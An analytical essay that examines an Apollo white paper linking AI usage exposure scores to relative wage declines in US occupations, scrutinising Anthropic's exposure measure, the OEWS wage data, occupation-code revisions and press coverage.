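# The Apollo paper on AI, wages and employment in US occupations

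## The paper and its claims

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) is a white paper by Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, on pay and employment in American occupations since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Edlich and Slok report that since 2023 inflation-adjusted pay has fallen about 6.7% behind in the occupations that use AI most, while employment there shows no detectable change. They sorted occupations with the help of records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whereas most earlier studies used estimates of what AI could do.

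Slok is a partner at Apollo and its chief economist. He writes the Daily Spark, a series of short notes usually built around a single chart, and announced the paper there on July 30, 2026 (Slok 2026). Apollo invests in credit, equity and real assets for institutions and private clients, and it sells retirement products. In a disclaimer at the end of the paper, Apollo attributes the views to the authors alone and warns that it may hold long or short positions that are inconsistent with those views. This does not count against the result, but readers should know that Apollo has money in the markets the paper discusses.

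The comparison covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Eleven of them, including computer programmers, customer service representatives, data entry keyers and financial analysts, are classed as high-exposure because they score at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure of AI use, which runs from 0 to 1. The paper uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in this group with the change in the other 310 occupations over the same period. The 6.7% is therefore a relative figure, and workers can fall behind by this measure while their pay rises.

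Edlich and Slok find the largest losses among low earners, at 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and no statistically significant effect in the highest-paid quarter. They estimate a 24.3% loss for service occupations but warn that the sample is small. They count 5.8 million workers, or 3.7% of the labor force, in high-exposure occupations. They multiply the wage effect by employment and average pay to estimate the lost income at $28 billion a year.

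Edlich and Slok infer from these results that firms are "capturing AI productivity gains through wage compression rather than workforce reduction." This goes beyond their data, which cover pay, headcount and an AI score for each occupation, but not the output, profits or pay decisions of any firm. Relative pay would fall if employers were keeping the gains from AI, but it would also fall if demand for these workers had weakened for some other reason, or if pay elsewhere had risen faster.

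The authors concede that their usage data come from one AI company, that they could match only 321 of roughly 800 occupations, and that the labor market was still settling after the pandemic in the years that matter most. They still present the result as "early causal evidence" and call the 5.8 million workers "a harbinger." Official projections put employment in the same occupations at only 5.9 million by 2032, so their expectation of much larger numbers depends on AI use spreading to occupations that are now below the cutoff.

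### Tasks, codes and real wages

Economists who study AI and work usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A machine may take over some of them while people go on doing the rest. For the United States, the tasks come from O*NET, a Labor Department database. Edlich and Slok say it covers around 830 occupations, with an average of 20 to 30 tasks each. Each task has a rating from 1 to 5 for its importance to the job.

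On July 14, Slok (2026) described an exposure score as a rating from 0 to 1 for how many of a job's tasks people could do, or already do, with AI. An invented occupation might have four tasks with importance ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 3. If AI handles the most important task and one of the least important, the simplest kind of score is 8/15, or 0.53. If it handles the two least important tasks instead, the score is 0.40, and the occupation falls below Apollo's cutoff.

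It matters a great deal whether an exposure score measures what AI could do or what it already does. Theoretical exposure is a judgment, based on job descriptions, of what AI could do. In one widely used version, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every O*NET task for how much a language model could help with it. Other scores are based on records of use, such as the one Microsoft researchers built from conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. The Apollo paper relies on observed exposure, a score Anthropic released in March 2026 that combines Claude usage with a test of whether AI could in theory do the task. Edlich and Slok call it the Anthropic Economic Index score.

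The two approaches give different results. The average score across the occupations each measure covers is 0.33 for Eloundou's theoretical measure, 0.17 for Anthropic's and 0.16 for Microsoft's. In a July 7 note for Apollo (2026), Slok wrote that the gap arises because the theoretical scores don't account for whether anyone has adopted AI for the task or whether it is worth the cost.

Edlich and Slok matched Anthropic's scores to wage figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) by occupation, using the six-digit codes of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). Every occupation in US official statistics has such a code. Customer service representatives, for instance, have the code 43-4051, in which 43 marks office and administrative support. Dropping occupations that appeared in only one of the two files reduced the number from about 800 to 321.

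Edlich and Slok use real wages, which are adjusted for inflation. If pay rises 6% while consumer prices rise 8%, the real wage falls by almost 2%. The paper expresses pay in the dollars of 1982–84, the base period of the US consumer price index, so the average real wage in its table for 2024 is only $24,866. Edlich and Slok note that without the adjustment almost every occupation would show rising pay. They apply the same inflation adjustment to every occupation, so inflation alone cannot explain why one group fell behind another.

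### Slok on AI and jobs before the paper

Slok spent the first half of 2026 arguing that AI had had no visible effect on the labor market. In February he wrote that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Ma, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the data*, 14 February), meaning the figures on employment, productivity and inflation. He was echoing the economist Robert Solow, who had said much the same of computers and productivity in the 1980s. Slok conceded that the effects might take time to appear, then added, "Maybe not." He guessed that AI would make labor more productive in some sectors without replacing it in all of them.

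Slok had become more definite by May 29, when he published a note titled "Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses." Burleigh (2026) described his case on June 1 in *Apollo chief economist says there’s ‘zero evidence’ AI is killing jobs*. Slok pointed to employment data from the payroll company ADP and to the Jevons paradox, the idea that when a technology makes a resource cheaper to use, people use more of it. Applied to work, it means that cheaper output creates more demand and so more jobs. He also wrote that the construction of data centers was pushing up the salaries of AI experts, whereas in July he would report downward pressure on pay.

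The note reached readers well beyond Apollo's clients. According to Digital Today, it was endorsed by Box chief executive Aaron Levie, Dell chief executive Michael Dell, and David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI policy. In June, Apollo's *Where Is the AI Jobs Crisis?* took the argument further. In an AI jobs crisis, Slok argued, job openings should collapse and unemployment should climb, but he saw the opposite.

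Slok's July 7 note for Apollo compared five exposure scores and found that they differ most for the jobs that people most often call at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. He wrote that anyone who hears that a job is highly exposed should first ask, "Exposed by which measure, and measuring what?" A week later, he observed that researchers agree about hairdressers and dancers but disagree about jobs that mix many kinds of task, some easy for AI and others hard.

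The paper that followed two weeks later is slightly at odds with these notes. Edlich and Slok repeat the finding that the scores disagree, but then choose one of the five because, they say, observed usage has been "the most accurate." They rerun their comparison with other cutoffs for high exposure, but not with the other four scores. By Slok's own standard, readers should want to know how the 6.7% figure would change under those scores. Equitable Growth, a Washington research organization, makes a similar point about the whole field. It says studies that rely on exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment, partly because researchers calculate the scores differently.

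Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, presented the paper as an economist's change of mind. (He also dates Slok's remark about macroeconomic data to April, two months after Ma had quoted it.) That reading seems too strong. Slok's position on jobs did not change, since "zero evidence" of losses in May and no detectable effect in July amount to the same claim. He added a claim about pay, based on a comparison between occupations that national totals would not reveal. The high-exposure group contains fewer than 4% of workers, so their pay could fall considerably without showing in the national average.

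He has since repeated both parts of the claim. On August 17 Slok (2026) cited travel agency employment, which has held steady at around 75,000 since early 2023, as another sign that disruption was "still not visible in the hard data." (Travel agents score 0.41 on Anthropic's measure, so they are in the paper's comparison group.) On September 3, in a note for Apollo (2026), he called downward pressure on pay without a significant loss of employment "our core view." In the paper, this was only what the evidence suggested.

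### Press coverage and first responses

Lichtenberg's Fortune article, published the same day as the paper, compared it with an essay by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics. Using research from Anthropic, whose data the Apollo paper also relies on, McCrory had concluded that the US labor market had "not yet taken a visible hit from AI." Lichtenberg rightly observed that both can be correct, because unemployment can stay flat while relative pay falls. His suggestion that smaller paychecks may explain why workers resist AI has much less support. The surveys he cites asked workers about their attitudes and conduct, which Edlich and Slok did not study.

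Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* followed, with a caveat that matters for the method. Data center construction has raised demand for electricians and building workers, whose occupations have low exposure. If their pay jumped, programmers and customer service representatives would fall behind by comparison even if their own wages had not changed. Business Insider also covered the paper on July 31. IT之家's *新研究：AI对就业市场的真正威胁不是失业，而是让加薪更困难* (2026), a Chinese summary of that story, reproduces a list of six high-exposure occupations, all with falling real pay. The list omits customer service representatives, by far the largest of the eleven, whose real pay rose between 2022 and 2024.

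As the story spread, coverage tended to present the relative gap as a pay cut. Axios told readers that "you'll make less money" in the job you keep. In mid-August, The Star's *AI isn't taking your job* (2026) described shrinking salaries and attributed them to employers wanting higher returns on their AI investments, a motive for which the paper has no direct evidence. *AI Could Hit Workers' Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (Michelle, 2026), published in the magazine Black Enterprise on September 16, came closer to the finding with its summary line that exposed occupations "may experience slower wage growth."

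Bloomberg interviewed Slok on August 22. According to PYMNTS's *Apollo Economist Says AI Affecting Wages More Than Employment* (2026), he said the dominant effect of AI so far had been a more dynamic economy, with new businesses forming at a record rate. Bloomberg contrasted his result with BLS figures showing a small fall in jobs across 18 exposed occupations. Coverage picked up again in mid-September, when TechRadar published Hale's *Study provides 'early evidence'* (2026) and CNBC asked academic economists about AI and wages.

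The most substantial criticism came in the CNBC story, from Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. He accepted that AI could reduce demand for some jobs and hold down their pay, but considered Apollo's sample too small for a convincing conclusion, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of the story. He also said the gap could mislead because part of it may reflect gains outside the exposed occupations. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, firms may spend the savings elsewhere and bid up other workers' pay.

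Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had significantly changed pay in any industry or group. But he thinks that in the United States, with its fluid labor market and thin safety net, AI may eventually reduce wages more than jobs, the pattern Edlich and Slok believe they have found. David Autor, also an economist at MIT, objected to starting from exposure, because knowing that an occupation is exposed to AI does not tell anyone whether its pay or employment will rise or fall.

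Slok has since reported figures that complicate his account of where the money went. He conceded that profit margins outside the largest technology companies had not yet risen (The Next Web, *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls*). In October, he said that both margins and revenue per employee were flat at 493 companies in the S&P 500 and had risen at the seven technology giants (EconoTimes, *Slok Says AI Token Costs Are Pressuring Margins at Some U.S. Companies*). Flat margins are weak evidence against him, because $28 billion a year is small beside US corporate profits and the cost of running AI could absorb it. Flat revenue per employee is harder to reconcile with his account, since it leaves open whether most of these firms have had any productivity gains to capture.

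## How Claude usage becomes an exposure score

Edlich and Slok sort occupations by a single number, Anthropic's exposure score. Anthropic first matches Claude conversations to job tasks, then combines the tasks into a score for each occupation. Choices at both stages affect which occupations are in the high-exposure group.

### From conversations to tasks

Anthropic launched the Economic Index in February 2025 to record the work people use Claude for. For the first release, Kunal Handa and colleagues matched conversations to O*NET tasks and added up the results by occupation. Computer and mathematical work accounted for 37.2% of conversations, arts and media for 10.3%, education and libraries for 9.3%, and office and administrative work for 7.9%.

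Anthropic has published several more rounds of data since. Edlich and Slok call their score the Anthropic Economic Index and date it to March 2026, but that name refers to the whole series. The occupation scores are a separate product, which Anthropic lists in its data repository under "Labor market impacts."

A classifier matches the text of each conversation to the O*NET task it most resembles, and Anthropic credits the occupation that typically performs that task. The procedure does not take into account who the user is. If a nurse asks Claude to repair the spreadsheet that schedules her ward's shifts, the conversation probably counts toward some office or computing job and adds nothing to the score for nurses. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs.

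For the same report, Anthropic surveyed Claude users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of what those people did with Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, which suggests how large the mismatch can be. Anthropic attributes this gap to managers mostly using Claude for other things. An occupation's score therefore measures how much of its kind of work people do with Claude, whatever their own jobs are. Some of the use behind the programmers' score probably comes from people who are not programmers.

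### From tasks to a score

The score comes from Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published on March 5, 2026. They describe it as a measure of "AI displacement risk." They wanted to identify tasks that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, could speed up and that are already "seeing automated usage in professional settings."

The exposure score starts from the theoretical ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. A task gets 1 if an LLM alone could cut the time it takes by half, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Eloundou's team assumed a model that could take in at most 2,000 words and had no access to recent facts. That was a fair description in early 2023 but is badly out of date now.

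A task that passes this test counts as covered if Claude's traffic from August and November 2025 includes enough work-related use for it. Massenkoff and McCrory give full weight to automated use, in which the user hands the task over with little further input ("translate this document"). They give half weight to augmentative use, in which Claude works alongside the user, for instance by checking what the user has written. A task also scores higher if more of its use comes through the API, which firms use to build Claude into their own software. Finally, they average the task scores, weighting each task by its share of working time.

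Put as arithmetic, the rule they describe in words comes to this:

score = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × coverage × weight)

Coverage is 1 for a feasible task with enough Claude use at work and 0 for any other task. The weight is 1 for automated use and 0.5 for augmentative use, and presumably somewhere in between for a task with both. The table applies the rule to an invented insurance clerk with four tasks.

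| Task | Share of time | Importance (1–5) | Could an LLM halve the time? | Use of Claude at work | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter claims in a database | 40% | 3 | Yes | Frequent, automated | 0.40 |
| Write letters to claimants | 20% | 3 | Yes | Frequent, augmentative | 0.10 |
| Rule on disputed claims | 15% | 5 | Yes | Too rare to count | 0 |
| Inspect damaged goods | 25% | 4 | No | None | 0 |

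The clerk scores 0.50, just enough to enter Apollo's high-exposure group. A purely theoretical score would be 0.75, since an LLM could also help with disputed claims. If clerks let Claude write the letters instead of writing them with its help, the observed score would rise to 0.60, even though they used AI for the same tasks. If they began to work with Claude on the data entry, the score would fall from 0.50 to 0.30.

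A score of 0.5 can therefore describe different jobs. Claude might do half the hours of work by itself, or it might assist with all of them. These two cases seem likely to affect pay differently, but the Apollo paper treats them as the same.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they made many judgment calls, including how much use is enough, how to treat partly feasible tasks, and how much more automation should count than assistance. They report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes under many alternative choices. This supports using the ranking, but Apollo uses a fixed cutoff. A choice that lowered every score slightly would keep the same ranking but push occupations just above the cutoff below it, such as statistical assistants (0.51) and software testers (0.52).

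An average also doesn't show how AI use is spread across a job's tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory chose it for simplicity, and they cite other economists who argue that employers' demand for workers falls less when AI use is concentrated in a few tasks.

### The scores

Computer programmers have the highest score, 74.5%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, followed by customer service representatives at 70.1% and data entry keyers at 67.1%. Much of the customer service score comes from API traffic, which suggests that companies have been building Claude into their own support systems. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero because their tasks rarely appear in the data. These occupations include cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

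Computer and mathematical jobs as a group score 33%, compared with 94% on the theoretical measure. Massenkoff and McCrory interpret the gap as showing how far use lags behind capability, and they list plausible reasons for the lag, including legal limits and the need for special software or human checking. For example, LLMs could help authorize drug refills, but they saw no one using Claude for this. Part of the gap, however, arises because augmentative use gets half weight. A category in which people worked alongside Claude on every feasible task would still score only about 47%.

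In the three months before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than workers with zero exposure. They were also more likely to have a graduate degree (17.4%, compared with 4.5% of workers with zero exposure). The low-paid occupations in which Edlich and Slok find the largest losses are therefore not typical of exposed work.

Edlich and Slok call observed usage the most accurate kind of measure, but they offer no test of accuracy. The Anthropic study comes closest to one by comparing the scores with official employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of exposure. Eloundou's theoretical measure alone shows no such relationship. Massenkoff and McCrory count this as some validation, since government analysts made the projections independently, though they admit that the relationship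 is slight. But the projections are not fully independent, because BLS staff have said that they used theoretical exposure scores, including Eloundou's, to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect. A match with forecasts is also weak evidence, because the forecasters could be wrong about AI in the same way as the score.

### Apollo's description of the score

Edlich and Slok say in their abstract that they rely on observed usage "rather than the theoretical exposure measures that dominate prior work." This overstates the contrast, because Anthropic's score includes one of those theoretical measures. A task that Eloundou's team rated as infeasible cannot count toward the score, however often people use Claude for it.

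The filter probably removes little, because tasks rated infeasible account for only 3% of Claude use. Tasks that an LLM could speed up without extra software account for 68%.

The half weight for augmentative use probably matters more. Massenkoff and McCrory counted automation twice as heavily because they wanted to measure the risk of displacement, but Edlich and Slok treat the result as a measure of adoption. If workers in two occupations used Claude for 80% of their working time, but one group handed the work over and the other worked alongside Claude, the occupations would score 0.8 and 0.4 and fall on opposite sides of Apollo's cutoff.

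This may affect a study of pay. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) also used Claude data, but measured exposure as the share of all Claude queries that relate to a task. It found that augmentative uses tend to go with higher wages and automated uses with lower ones. This correlation does not show that automation lowered pay, but it would be useful to rerun the Apollo comparison with both kinds of use counted equally.

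Edlich and Slok also write that the score weights tasks by importance, but Anthropic weights them by time. For the invented clerk, importance weights would cut the score from 0.50 to 0.30, because the automated task takes 40% of the clerk's time but accounts for only a fifth of the total importance. They may have confused the score with a measure in Anthropic's January 2026 report, which estimates how much of each job Claude can perform by weighting tasks by importance and by how often Claude succeeds at them. Apollo's scores for programmers, customer service representatives and data entry keyers match those of Massenkoff and McCrory, so Edlich and Slok appear to have used the right data but described it wrongly.

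The paper's claim that Anthropic is the only AI provider to have released usage data for research seems inconsistent with its own tables, which include a score derived from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot.

### Other measures of exposure

The Copilot score is the most similar to Anthropic's. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) sorted conversations into work activities and distinguished what the user was trying to achieve from what the AI did. An occupation scores highly if people use Copilot for its activities, Copilot completes them successfully, and those activities make up a significant part of the job. The Microsoft team does not try to predict displacement. It warns that debates about automation and augmentation often confuse what a technology can do with its downstream effects, which implicitly argues against building the automation/augmentation distinction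 into a score.

No occupation scores above 0.49 on the Copilot measure, so Apollo's cutoff of 0.5 would leave the high-exposure group empty. Repeating the comparison with Copilot data would require a different cutoff, and the result might depend on the cutoff chosen.

Edlich and Slok report two more theoretical scores. Felten, Raj and Seamans linked ten applications of AI to the abilities that each occupation requires. Eisfeldt and colleagues compared the wording of occupational descriptions and job postings with descriptions of AI skills and technologies. The table gives the correlations that Edlich and Slok calculated between all five measures. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

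| | Felten | Eisfeldt | Eloundou | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Felten | | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Eisfeldt | | | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Eloundou | | | | 0.71 |

Anthropic's score differs most from the others. Its highest correlation with any of the other four measures is 0.65, which is lower than any correlation among those four. The Copilot score is also based on usage, but it is closer to all three theoretical measures than to Anthropic's, so the main division does not seem to be between theory and usage. Differences in coverage may explain part of this, since Apollo has Anthropic scores for only 321 occupations and other scores for up to 798. Even so, the table suggests that much of the difference comes from who uses Claude and the weights Anthropic chose, and would not appear in every measure of real use.

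The five scores also disagree more about highly exposed occupations, which matter most to Apollo. Edlich and Slok calculated the spread of the scores for each occupation. It averages 0.205 for occupations with an average score below 0.5 and 0.247 for those above, a statistically significant difference. Their table shows that the spread also varies more within the high-exposure group, with a standard deviation of 0.090 compared with 0.075 in the low group. Edlich and Slok say it varies less, and suggest that highly exposed occupations are more uniformly hard to classify. They seem to have inverted the ratio of the two variances.

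Surveys avoid guessing a user's job from a conversation, because workers report their jobs themselves. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (first released in April 2026 and revised in August), Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of workers about their occupations, their tasks and whether they use generative AI for those tasks. They built two indexes from the answers: the share of workers in each occupation who use AI, and the share of people doing each task who use AI for it.

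Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow." According to its summary, adoption reaches 20% of workers in over four-fifths of occupations and for over two-fifths of tasks, but it reaches half of workers in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks. People who do very similar work often differ in whether they use AI, and a score for a whole occupation cannot capture that. Apollo's high-exposure group must therefore include many workers who do not use AI, although their pay could still be affected if employers set it for the whole occupation.

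The survey also has limits. Workers may misremember or misreport what they do, and the survey counts someone who occasionally uses AI for a task as a user, just like someone who relies on it every day. Anthropic's records are better here because they show how people use Claude for a task and whether they hand the task over to it.

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined the two approaches in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). It sorted occupations into four categories using three theoretical sources and two based on Claude and Copilot usage. Pooling the sources makes the result depend less on any one company's customers, but it mixes what AI could do with what it does. According to the technology publication TechInformed, BLS says the categories do not separate automation from augmentation and are not forecasts of wages or employment.

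*Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, notes that older measures of computerization singled out lower-paid workers in routine jobs, whereas recent measures based on AI capabilities point to analytical, administrative and managerial work. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether the exposed group appears low-paid or well-paid, which matters for a paper about who loses pay.

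### What one company's users can represent

Claude's users differ from the American workforce as a whole. In Anthropic's June survey, about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs. Those jobs account for a similar share of Claude use but only 4% of US employment. Women made up only 12% of the linked sample, and workers in transport, food service and construction were scarce. The survey left out infrequent users, so Claude's whole user base may be more representative.

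Massenkoff and McCrory's method reduces this bias but does not remove it. A task needs only enough use to pass a threshold, so a large number of programming requests can raise programmers' scores only so far. But programmers use Claude so heavily that even their less common tasks pass the threshold, while tasks in occupations that rarely use Claude may not, even if workers do them every day with ChatGPT or Copilot. Claude data can probably show that AI does a given kind of work somewhere, but they are much weaker evidence that AI does not do it.

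Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the scores come from one provider but say they should be read as a "conservative lower bound on realized adoption." This description of the scores is mostly right. Data from other companies would add covered tasks and remove none, although it might lower a score if those companies' users worked alongside AI more than Claude's users do.

One of their arguments for the lower bound is flawed, however. They cite Bick and colleagues' finding that chat records overcount generic activities, such as editing and programming, and infer that the scores understate AI's reach. But misclassifying a conversation also counts it toward the wrong occupation. If an engineer has Claude tidy up a report and the classifier files it under editing, the score for editors may be too high and the score for engineers too low. Splitting the count among similar tasks, as Massenkoff and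 McCrory do, spreads the error across those tasks.

Even if Claude usage is a lower bound on AI adoption, the 6.7% figure could be too large or too small, because it depends on which occupations are above the cutoff. If some occupations in the comparison group use AI heavily through other companies' products, and AI has reduced their pay too, the true effect would be larger than Apollo's estimate. But if Claude's popularity with software developers has filled the group above the cutoff with jobs that had a bad few years for other reasons, the estimate would be too large. It isn't possible to tell from the scores which error is bigger.

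Newer usage data might change the groups. Massenkoff and McCrory promised to update the scores, but the June report compared the existing scores with users' own answers without recalculating them. Anthropic's Index dashboard was still dated June 26 in mid-November. In September, Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) introduced a separate index for physical work. It found that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks.

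The June survey asked respondents how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were higher than the observed scores for their occupations, and Anthropic concluded that people use AI for more than its measure captures. But the survey question is closer to a theoretical measure, and the survey reached unusually heavy users.

The June report's account of how use is changing gives better grounds for expecting scores to rise. Anthropic says its newest users bring Claude tasks from lower-paid work, which could raise the scores of occupations that had too little use to count in 2025. People also delegate more when they use Claude Code, a tool that can work for long stretches without supervision. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of conversation in the ordinary chat product but one prompt in Claude Code. Under Massenkoff and McCrory's rule, more delegation would move tasks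 from half weight toward full weight, so some occupations now in Apollo's comparison group could cross the cutoff even if their workers used AI for nothing new.

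## What the official wage data can show over time

Edlich and Slok take their wage data from Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers that BLS runs with state agencies. No other regular source gives pay for about 830 detailed occupations, so economists tend to use it to compare the pay of occupations such as programmers and cashiers. Edlich and Slok use it to follow the same occupations over eleven years, which is harder because BLS designed the survey to show what each occupation pays at one point in time.

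### Six panels, one date

Each May and November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics contacts a panel of between 186,000 and 189,000 establishments, meaning single workplaces such as a shop or an office. A year's estimates combine the latest six panels, or about 1.1 million establishments over three years. The largest workplaces receive the survey only once in three years, so a shorter window would miss many of them.

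The pooled wages come from different dates, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) updates the older ones. Through the May 2020 estimates, it raised them in line with its Employment Cost Index. Since 2021 it has used growth rates from a model of the survey's own data. According to the BLS *Frequently Asked Questions*, both methods assume that pay in a detailed occupation, in a given area and industry, moves much like pay in a broader group of occupations. Researchers studying AI are looking for occupations where pay moves differently from pay in the broader group.

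Suppose pay in computing jobs rises by 4 points a year, and programmers' pay rises at the same rate until May 2023, then stays at 100. In the May 2024 estimates, only the newest panel would enter at 100. BLS would update the November 2023 wages to 102 and those in the four older panels to 104. The published figure would be 103, so the survey would show only a quarter of the 4 points by which programmers had fallen behind.

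The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis." Besides the pooling, it cites changes in occupation codes and in its own methods. *OEWS Wages*, a guide from California's labor agency, the EDD, gives the same advice. Edlich and Slok do not mention the warning.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) also uses OEWS this way, but checks the results against job postings. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure is associated with 4.9% lower wages in OEWS and 8.7% lower wages in the postings. Pooling would make the OEWS figure smaller, but even without pooling, pay offered to new hires probably reacts faster than average pay.

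The survey's measure of pay also excludes benefits and nonproduction bonuses, which could matter for financial analysts. Its annual figures assume a full-time year of 2,080 hours, so they would not reflect a cut in hours. The survey doesn't collect workers' age or education either. If firms stopped hiring junior programmers, average pay in the occupation could rise without anyone getting a raise.

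### How much of the data postdates ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Panels in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* survey have reference dates of May 12 and November 12, according to the survey's history, so the November 2022 panel describes pay shortly before the release. The May 2023 estimates pool six panels, from November 2020 to May 2023, and only the last came after the release. The May 2024 estimates include three panels from after the release, and the May 2025 estimates include five.

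Edlich and Slok count all of 2023, 2024 and 2025 as the period after ChatGPT. Across the three years, nine of the 18 panels, exactly half, meet that description. (Some panels count more than once, because they feed into several years' estimates.)

This makes the 6.7% harder to interpret. Pay in the high-exposure occupations could have dropped suddenly and permanently just after ChatGPT's release. If BLS had then updated the older wages at the rate of unaffected jobs, and every panel had equal weight, the average measured effect would be half the true one, so the real drop would have to be about 13%. If the gap had opened steadily instead, it would have reached roughly a quarter of pay by May 2025.

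Losses that large are hard to reconcile with Edlich and Slok's view that corporate adoption of AI "remains in its early stages." Part of the 6.7% seems likely to have other causes, such as a slowdown that began before ChatGPT or changes in how BLS measures these occupations. The pooling could instead mean that they have badly underestimated the damage, but that seems less likely.

The wage data also predate the usage data. The newest wages, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), came out on May 15, 2026, but are for May 2025. The Claude traffic used to calculate the exposure scores is from later in 2025, so Edlich and Slok sort occupations by how people used AI after the last wage in their data. That is reasonable if the same occupations were already the heaviest users in 2023, but Edlich and Slok give no evidence that they were.

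### New codes for old jobs

The government revised the SOC codes in 2018, and BLS phased the new ones into the survey between May 2019 and May 2021. For the 2019 and 2020 estimates, it had to combine answers collected under both systems, so it temporarily merged occupations that it could not separate. The revision affected five of Apollo's 11 high-exposure occupations. The last column of the table lists the years that have data under the current code.

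| Occupation and current code | 2015–2018 | 2019–2020 | Years under current code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers, 15-1251 | Same job, code 15-1131 | Current code | 2019–2025 |
| Database architects, 15-1243 | Within database administrators | Merged with database administrators | 2021–2025 |
| Software testers, 15-1253 | No separate code | Merged with software developers | 2021–2025 |
| Medical records specialists, 29-2072 | Within a broader group of records technicians | Merged with other health technicians | 2021–2025 |
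| Financial and investment analysts, 13-2051 | "Financial analysts," same code | Merged with other financial specialists | 2015–2018, 2021–2025 |

The other six, including customer service representatives and data entry keyers, kept their codes throughout.

Edlich and Slok describe a table for converting the household survey's codes to SOC codes, but none for linking old SOC codes to new ones. Their number of observations suggests that they did not make that link. Tracking 321 occupations for 11 years should give 3,531 observations, but they have 3,296, a shortfall of 235. Looking up occupations by their current codes would miss at least 138 observations for the occupations in Table B1 that BLS merged in 2019 and 2020. Occupations that only changed code, such as programmers, would each lose four years of data, and about two dozen of them would account for the rest of the shortfall. This explanation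 is consistent with the numbers but not certain, because BLS also withholds some estimates for quality or confidentiality.

If it is right, the 11 high-exposure occupations, the group that matters most, would lack 24 of their 88 observations from before 2023, or 27%, compared with about 9% for the other occupations. Three of the 11 would have a baseline of only 2021 and 2022, when the labor market was still recovering from the pandemic. The data could not show whether pay in those three was already slipping before 2021.

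Financial analysts' pay is hard to compare over time for a different reason. Their occupation code, 13-2051, stayed the same, but the occupation it covers changed. Average pay under that code may have changed between 2018 and 2021 simply because BLS was counting different people.

Every way of making the series consistent has a drawback. BLS's merged categories could extend it back, but they would combine software testers, who score 0.52, with software developers, who score 0.29, and the merged occupation might no longer count as highly exposed. Dropping the five affected occupations would leave a consistent series for the other six, which would be a useful check even though it would make a small group smaller.

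### New methods in 2021 and 2022

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) changed how it calculates the estimates in May 2021. Under the new method, MB3, it models pay and staffing at every workplace for which it has no usable answers, usually from ten similar workplaces that did respond. BLS cites research showing that MB3 gives better estimates than the old method, but estimates from earlier years are still not comparable with the newer ones.

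BLS also changed how it uses the wages employers report, and it completed the switch in the first year of Apollo's "after" period. Before the May 2022 estimates, it sorted the wages that private and local government employers reported into 12 intervals and gave everyone in an interval the same value. It then began to use the reported wages themselves, where it had them, for panels from May 2020 onward. One of the six panels behind the May 2022 estimates was older than that, so the May 2023 estimates were the first to use the new method for all six.

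Apollo's method removes a change in measured pay only if the change is the same in every occupation. The switch from intervals to actual wages could easily have affected some occupations more than others, for instance those where much of the pay was near the edge of an interval. BLS does not publish the size of this effect for each occupation, so even its direction is unclear for the 11 occupations that matter here.

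BLS also changed who assigns workers to occupations. Until 2017, medium and large employers generally received a form listing likely occupations and sorted their own staff into them. Since November 2017, employers have reported job titles and duties, and BLS staff have assigned the codes. Someone who writes software might be coded as a programmer or a software developer, depending on how the employer describes the job. If better-paid programmers were gradually retitled as developers, average pay for programmers would fall even if everyone's pay rose.

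### 321 occupations out of about 800

Edlich and Slok say that both of their sources cover around 800 occupations, and that the number drops to 321 because Anthropic, to protect privacy, withholds scores for occupations with few observations. They call the missing occupations "niche and rare."

This explanation does not fit the numbers. The current SOC has 867 detailed occupations, so two lists of 800 drawn from it must share more than 700. BLS publishes some occupations only in combination with others, which would prevent some matches but not hundreds.

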